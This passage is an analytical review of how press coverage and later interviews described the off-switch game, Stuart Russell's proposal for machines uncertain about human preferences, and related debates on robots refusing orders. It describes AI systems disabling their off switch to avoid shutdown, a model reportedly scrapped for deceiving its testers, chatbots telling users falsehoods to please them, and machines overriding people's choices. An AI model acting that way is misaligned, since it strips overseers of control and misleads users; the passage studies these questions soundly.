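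Several stories also put events in the wrong order. BGR, Geere and EEDesignIt's *Self-doubting robots override humans' wishes* reported that a confident robot switched itself back on after a human had switched it off. In the game, the robot moves first. If it avoids shutdown, it does so by disabling the switch before the human can use it, so it never learns what she would have decided.

Geere added that a robot with little confidence stayed off "even if it judged that it was doing a good job". This makes it sound as if the robot obeys against its own estimate of what is best. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person has a noise level of 10. Before she decides, the robot expects the action to be worth 4. If she presses the switch, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the action is good from 80% to 55%, and its expected value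 falls to −3.5. The robot still thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad, but it now prefers to be off because her decision has changed its estimate. Templeton came closest to explaining this when he wrote that robots need to trust people's observations more than their own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved what each player's best move would be and drew graphs from their formulas. They did not train a robot, but some stories described the work as an experiment. ZME Science wrote that the team had "set up an experiment", and Templeton wrote that confident robots "learned to deactivate the switch". The proofs apply to an ideal robot under stated assumptions, whereas an experiment would have shown what an actual program did.

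ZME Science also reported that a robot with high confidence would never let the human switch it off, while one with low confidence always would. Neither claim is true in general. The table uses the same payoffs of +10 and −20, but the person now makes mistakes at a fixed rate.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | How often the person errs | Acting at once | Waiting | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
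| 99% | 1% | 9.7 | 9.8 | Wait |
| 99% | 10% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Act |
| 80% | 10% | 4.0 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 80% | 40% | 4.0 | 3.2 | Act |

How well a person judges can be enough to make a very confident robot wait for their decision, or an unsure one bypass them. BGR and Geere left out human error, so their readers could have concluded that making a robot unsure is enough to make it defer. Gizmodo Australia did mention that the robot's behaviour also depends on how far it trusts human decisions. Most of the other stories introduced human error through the example of a child in a self-driving car, a version of the paper's toddler example.

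ZME Science also added its own examples, including a robot nurse whose delirious patient orders it to shut down. The paper's model of human error handles this case badly because a noisily rational person rarely makes mistakes when a lot is at stake. If the treatment is worth 100 to the patient and her noise level is 10, she will wrongly stop it only about once in 22,000 times. Suppose the robot starts with a 99% probability that the treatment is worth +100 and a 1% probability that it is worth −100. After she orders it to stop, it will be less than 1% sure that the treatment is good and will let her switch it off. Delirium affects judgement even when the stakes are high, so the robot would need a different model of its patient.

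### The Facebook example

Four of the six stories brought up Facebook, which the paper doesn't discuss. The example came from Hadfield-Menell, who told New Scientist that the site's news feed showed what happens when a machine is too confident. ZME Science quoted him as saying that with this kind of thinking, "we might not have had such a problem with fake news". EEDesignIt went further, reporting that the researchers claimed less confidence could have averted the problem. Templeton added Microsoft's racist Twitter bot to the failures that the research might prevent.

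The off-switch game supports the example only loosely. A feed that is unsure which posts people will click on has no reason to ask whether clicks are what they want. Its designers would have to make it uncertain about that too, and choose someone for it to ask. In the game, the person at the switch is the one whose preferences count, but a moderator who checks posts for a feed is judging for millions of readers. Templeton noticed part of this difficulty. He imagined someone ordering a news bot never to publish articles with a certain political slant, even accurate ones. He suggested that the bot might do better to trust what it knew of people's reading habits, but that would make it close to the feed that caused the trouble.

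A smaller detail, about planned research, also changed as the story spread. ZME Science reported that Hadfield-Menell planned to study how a robot behaves when it knows more about its own usefulness, such as a coffee robot that knows people want coffee in the morning. EEDesignIt described giving robots more information as the researchers' proposed way to set the robots' confidence at the right level.

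EEDesignIt, which credits a TechXplore article, also had the most misleading headline, "Self-doubting robots override humans' wishes". It reverses the finding and contradicts the article's own text, in which the self-confident robots override people. The mistake is easy to make because "self-doubt" doesn't distinguish between a robot's doubt that it knows what a person wants, which gives it a reason to wait for her decision, and its doubt about her judgement, which gives it a reason to bypass her.

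### Robots that say no

By 2017, readers might already have seen what seemed to be the opposite story. The World Economic Forum (2015) had reported that Briggs and Scheutz wanted robots to refuse orders when they had a good reason. It called their robot Dempster and said that it calculated risks much as people do, though the robot in their paper checked a list of conditions. Ackerman covered the same laboratory for IEEE Spectrum in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, which opened with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under a photograph captioned "Never trust a human!"

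Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* explained the idea more soberly. A machine may take a command too literally or carry it out without considering the consequences. Even Asimov, whose robots had to obey people, made an exception for orders that would lead to someone getting hurt.

In the Scientific American podcast *Getting Robots to Say No*, the interviewer imagined laughing at a friend's jokes and saying "This guy is killing me", prompting a robot bodyguard to attack the friend. Briggs replied that the robot would need fairly sophisticated reasoning to infer from a side comment that it should protect someone. He said his group was mainly interested in cases where a robot should not act. The imagined robot has misunderstood what its owner wants, which is the problem the Berkeley group works on. A rule against harming people might stop the attack, but the robot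 would still infer that its owner was in danger.

The two proposals are compatible, although a reader who saw both stories could reasonably have concluded that researchers at Berkeley wanted obedient robots and that Briggs and Scheutz, then at Tufts University, wanted disobedient ones. A robot that lets someone switch it off ends up doing nothing, and so does a robot that refuses to walk off a table. Engineers could build one robot that allows the first and refuses the second. Overriding an order by doing something else is riskier than refusing it, and readers could not tell the two apart from the headlines.

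The articles about humble robots blurred the difference further. Gizmodo Australia went from the child in the car to a future breathalyser app that stops its drunken owner from tweeting at three in the morning. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a car that doesn't let a toddler interrupt what it is doing, but it doesn't address machines that stop an adult from doing something herself, as the app would. To justify the app, its designers would need a reason to think its owner didn't really want to post the tweet, and a reason to let a machine decide.

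### Talks, books and a long magazine article

Russell's own popular accounts explain more clearly what the robot is unsure about. In a 2017 TED talk, he described a robot which reasons that a person would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong. It leaves the switch alone because it doesn't want to do anything wrong. This is a good short explanation of the theorem, but it assumes a person who never makes mistakes. Later in the talk, Russell brought up human error, using the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee played moves that lost him games, though he obviously didn't want to lose. Russell said a machine would therefore need a model of the limits of human thinking. He didn't apply this to the off switch, which a person with the same limits might press at the wrong moment.

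Stuart Russell made the case for uncertain machines again in The New York Times in October 2019, and in the last of his four BBC Reith Lectures in December 2021. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book on how machine-learning systems come to do things their designers didn't intend, goes into more of the complications. Its chapter on uncertainty covers the off-switch game, Milli and colleagues' work on obedience, and inverse reward design. Its readers therefore learn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may override her when it shouldn't, which hardly any of the shorter accounts mention. The book predates AssistanceZero and the work on assistants that know things their users don't.

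In January 2020, Quanta Magazine published one of the most detailed magazine accounts. It opens with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world into a paperclip factory, then moves to a present-day case, YouTube's recommendations, so that readers don't dismiss the problem as science fiction. It also describes how Russell concluded early in his career that people can't be rational, because nobody can calculate which action now will turn out best after trillions of later ones. He thought people instead pursue vague long-term goals through nearer ones and focus mostly on what is in front of them. A robot would have to work in a similar way, or at least understand that people do.

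Two details in the article are misleading. It says that a machine's "only goal should be to learn more about what our preferences are", but a robot with that goal would keep questioning its owner and never do what the owner wanted. Russell's first principle, which the article quotes correctly a few lines later, is that the machine should satisfy people's preferences, and learning about them is a means to that. The article also illustrates robots that learn what people want with the self-driving cars that back up at junctions, although those cars were using other drivers' preferences to pursue their own goals.

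### Sceptics

Some critics in the press denied that the problem exists. In a 2015 interview with Tech Insider, Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, argued that a machine would have no reason to preserve itself unless somebody built in a drive to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the interview as one of the informal arguments they wanted to test. They answer with Russell's point that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Russell had already answered a related objection in Scientific American in 2016. He wrote that people who say we can just switch the machines off talk as if a superintelligent machine would be "too stupid to think of that possibility".

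Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered Russell in The New York Times a few weeks after his 2019 article. One of his examples was a climate-control system that decides to reduce carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be more intelligent than people in every way and still have so little common sense. In her view, intelligence can't be separated from goals, values and an understanding of context.

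Her objection works well against stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, such as the King Midas story as applied to AI. Language models partly support her objection, since they usually understand loosely worded requests. But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was deceptive. To deceive its testers, a model generally needs some idea of what they are looking for.

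Mitchell's argument also barely addresses the research on human error. The smoker's robot could have excellent common sense and still not be able to tell whether to trust what she said at breakfast or what she said after lunch.

### What Russell asks for now

Russell wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that solving the safety problem looked "feasible but not easy", and that there were probably decades left to prepare for superintelligent machines. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports that by late 2026 he was telling an audience in India that artificial general intelligence was one to four years away. The forecasts aren't about quite the same thing, but he clearly thinks much less time is left. In his interviews from September to November 2026, he talked more about what governments should require than about how to build a machine that is unsure what people want.

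In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He asked for the "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing a system. Manufacturers can't sell an aeroplane or a medicine until they have shown that it is safe, and he wanted a similar barrier for AI. He said Amodei's essay recognised this too. At the event in India, he said that Chinese AI companies must pass government tests to get the licences they need, while American companies disclaim liability for any harm their systems cause. Neither report mentions machines that are uncertain about what people want.

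In October, Russell spoke to The Information about OpenAI's decision to scrap its model. "I think it's about time," he said. InternetUA covered the interview in Ukrainian under the headline *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible", 2026). Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because it makes people think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

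Russell's proposal for an uncertain machine starts from the belief that nobody can tell a machine exactly what people want, but the headline makes it sound as though he has given up. InternetUA reports his diagnosis and his call for state certification but omits this proposal. The Information tagged its own article with the term "assistance games", so the idea probably came up in the interview and was left out of the retelling.

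In *TI pioneer*, an interview with ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, Russell said that chatbots learn in training to please their users, even when that means telling them something false. According to the site's summary, his remedy is an AI that is never completely certain of its goal and that, when it lacks information, falls back on the interests of humanity as a whole, not just those of its user. He also discussed the first edition of his textbook, from 1994, which defined an intelligent agent as one that maximises some measure of performance. He now thinks he overlooked a flaw in that definition, because no single measure can include everything that matters.

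In the same interview, Russell called for safeguards that don't depend on the machine's objectives. He wanted chip makers to build in locks that would stop dangerous systems from running, because nobody can prevent people from copying software. He also wanted a cryptographically protected off switch that a system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. In 2016, he and his colleagues had looked for a way to give a machine its own incentive to leave its off switch alone, but the cryptographic switch is meant for machines that may have no such incentive.

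Certification is compatible with machines that are uncertain about what people want, since a regulator can require a system to remain under human control without prescribing how to build it. Interviewers also chose the questions, and after the events of 2026 they mostly asked about catastrophe. So the interviews are better evidence of what the public now hears from Russell than of what he is working on.

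In November, Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and consider their own existence more important than that of human beings. *The Off-Switch Game* states in its abstract that a machine's drive to preserve itself "is not caused by a built-in instinct" but follows from having a goal. His more recent argument that language models pick up human aims by imitation may explain the change, though the NDTV report doesn't mention it. Making a machine uncertain about what people want could help if it resists shutdown only because it is certain of its goal, but would not remove a learned aim of self-preservation.
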